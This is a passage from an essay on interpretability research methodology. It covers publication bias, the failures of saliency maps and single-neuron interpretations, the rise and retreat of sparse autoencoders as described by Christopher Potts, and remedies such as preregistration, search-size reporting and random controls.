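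Unpublished failures have a similar effect across a field. If 20 teams test the same wrong claim and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, on average one team will find support for it. If only that team publishes, every published result will support the claim.

Publishing a failure takes some determination. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how its researchers kept getting promising results for SAEs that disappeared whenever they worked harder on a baseline. They had wanted SAEs to succeed, and only gradually came to see a rigorous negative result as a contribution. If they had stopped looking for baselines a little earlier, they might have published a positive result in good faith. Smith and colleagues released their negative results on detecting harmful intent as an informal post because they didn't think the material suited a paper. The post still reached many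 people, but one from a less prominent team might not have.

### Saliency maps and single neurons

Researchers had been misled in similar ways before SAEs became popular. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) discusses two cases, saliency maps and single neurons.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a network's decision. Researchers typically make one by calculating how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output. If the map for a photograph of a cat highlights the ears, people naturally conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears. The maps are attractive and easy to read, and researchers applied them widely, including to medical images.

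In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depended on what the network had learned. They gave some networks random weights and trained others on data with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled a lorry. Many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps for these networks as for normally trained ones. An edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using a network, often produced images very similar to these maps.

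Leavitt and Morcos explain that saliency methods naturally emphasise edges, which people also find meaningful. The maps would therefore have looked sensible whether or not they reflected anything about the network. One experiment found that saliency maps didn't help people predict a network's answers, and another found that they helped only slightly.

Interpretations of single neurons began with neurons that respond selectively, such as one in a text model that tracked whether a review was positive. Other researchers later ablated this neuron and found little effect on the model's ability to judge sentiment, even though its selective response had suggested that the model relied on it.

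Ablation can be a misleading test of whether networks need selective neurons, because a trained network may have come to depend on a neuron it could have learned to do without, or may have another neuron that can do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained image networks with a penalty that discouraged neurons from responding to particular classes. These networks performed about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. This is good evidence that networks don't need selective neurons, but ordinary networks may still use the ones they have. The ablation evidence is also mixed, because one study of language models found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating others.

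### How the case of SAEs compares

The main weakness of saliency maps is that they can give appealing results for a network that has learned nothing, and SAEs share it. The passages that activate a latent most strongly are persuasive in the same way as a saliency map that highlights an ear. If a latent is active only on legal text, readers may infer that the model uses it for legal text, just as they might with a selective neuron.

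Leavitt and Morcos recommended that researchers study patterns spread across many neurons instead of single neurons. SAE latents fit this recommendation, since each latent's direction can involve every neuron in a layer. But researchers still judged latents largely by the inputs that activate them, the same practice that had caused problems with single neurons.

SAEs have some advantages over saliency maps. Researchers can test a latent's label on new text and ablate its direction, whereas a saliency map describes one input and gives no obvious prediction about the next. Controls also separate trained models from random ones more clearly for SAEs, at least on some measures, such as how many latents reappear after retraining.

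SAEs give researchers more room to search than neurons do. A network has a fixed set of neurons, but anyone who dislikes one SAE dictionary can train another with a different size, layer or sparsity setting. People who expect to find a certain feature can keep adjusting the settings until it appears. Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE with random parts can do well on several standard tests, so a good score doesn't prove that the search has succeeded.

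### How researchers embraced SAEs and then left them

In 2026, Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped develop DAS and AxBench, gave a critical account of the field's history. In his view, people more or less equated interpretability with SAEs from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. He compares this to talking with someone about carpentry and eventually realising that they mean hammers. Junior researchers he met often thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach.

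Potts thinks Golden Gate Claude persuaded the field to focus on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), despite the lack of any comparison with simpler methods. In August 2024 he wrote publicly that this focus seemed premature, since SAEs had no record of successes that would justify neglecting other methods. He thinks the mathematical argument for SAEs was too weak to make up for the missing record, and that researchers should have spread their effort over several methods.

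Potts finds the retreat from SAEs just as hard to justify. He says most negative results had little influence until influential people who had worked on SAEs began to publish their own doubts. Opinion then changed very quickly. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving SAE research lower priority, and Anthropic seemed to move on to transcoders around the same time. Potts complains that people began to doubt the whole field because one tool had disappointed them.

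This is the view of one researcher, Potts, who has a stake in it because he works on rival methods. He doesn't support it with a count of papers or a survey of opinion. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe early excitement followed by fading optimism, so his outline is probably right. But the retreat was far from complete, since researchers were still publishing new SAE methods and tests throughout 2026. If Potts is right about the causes, researchers changed their minds twice without much new evidence about whether particular latents were real.

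### Whether a young field needs strict tests

One could object that interpretability is too young for strict testing. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) argues that young sciences often depend on observations that nobody yet knows how to measure. Someone had to see cells under a microscope before anyone could count white blood cells. Researchers in a mature field can design an experiment to decide between two theories, but those in a young field may not have thought of the right theory yet. A nineteenth-century physicist listing explanations for the Sun's energy, for example, would have left out nuclear physics.

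Olah and Jermyn are also wary of numbers that look rigorous, because a team can measure something carefully without knowing whether it tracks the property they care about. In their own work, summary statistics made a change to SAE training look promising until they inspected the features by hand. Chanin's tests of SAE benchmarks and Chen's shortcut both support this worry.

Their alternative is to look for what they call the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or come from the instrument. Cherry-picking does no harm when a single example is this strong. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells would have been convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them.

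But Olah and Jermyn add that the structure must come from the object under study, and they warn that much of the structure in saliency maps comes from the image. The passages that activate a latent most strongly can have the same problem. A set of passages about contract law has plenty of structure, but all of it could come from the text. By their standard, a striking set of passages is a reason to investigate a latent but doesn't establish that the model uses it.

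Potts sympathises with the case for free exploration but thinks it has a drawback. He began his career in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky presented his Minimalism as a "program" in 1995 and people joke that it still hasn't become a theory. Without agreed tests, he argues, well-known groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to defend every assumption. If an outsider's odd idea does well on a benchmark, it will at least get a hearing. He grants that benchmarks can also tempt people to make small improvements to old ideas. He therefore wants researchers to keep making new benchmarks, and he notes that his team built AxBench in a few months with very little money.

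These positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for statistical controls but exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Researchers can publish a strange latent because it is interesting, provided they give that as the reason, but problems start when someone else cites it as a finding.

### Remedies and their costs

Recording predictions before seeing the results makes it harder to reword a claim afterwards. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, the researchers saved a dated public plan for each model before calculating anything on the held-out data. Each plan listed the data and layers they would use, how they would find a direction, and six predictions with a passing threshold for each. They then reported every miss. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More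 Holonomy?* revised its recorded plan once, but readers can see the revision in its public version history.

The main drawback of advance registration is reduced flexibility, since researchers have to choose their measurements before they know which ones work. Plans to enforce it can also lapse. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports that the team wrote a program to enforce advance registration but never connected it, and found no sign that it had ever run.

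Recording a prediction also doesn't oblige researchers to publish the result. The usual remedy is a registered report, in which reviewers judge the plan before any results exist. A workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS tried this in 2020. Registered reports should lead to more published negative results, but researchers have to wait for a review before they can start, which is a serious drawback when models change every few months.

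Researchers can report the size of a search in one sentence, such as "We tested 16,384 latents in each of three layers and show the best one." Readers can then estimate how many hits to expect by chance. This works less well for informal searching, because few people count the latents they glanced at and rejected.

Catalogues could attach evidence to every label, including the text it came from, the number of latents searched, and the causal tests it has passed or failed. Chen recommends printing each score beside the best score a rule can get without reading the label. This would take up space and make many entries look unimpressive, but someone who wants to steer a model could see at once when a label has only been shown to predict activations.

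Controls cost more for SAEs than for many other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many comparisons need no retraining and that 20 random versions are enough for a test at the 5% level, because a result would beat all 20 by chance only 1 time in 21 (4.8%). But an SAE control may mean training another SAE, and Potts estimates that the computing for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection alone would cost over $200,000. It would be cheaper for whoever releases a collection to train the control SAEs once and publish them alongside it, though a flaw in these shared controls could mislead many teams at once.

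Withdrawing labels that fail may be the hardest remedy to maintain, because somebody has to decide when a failure is serious enough, and the work earns little credit. A label that fails on web text can still be right for chat, and then narrowing it is better than deleting it. The catalogue should keep the old label visible, with the reason for the change and a list of the explanations that used it, so people can check which still hold.
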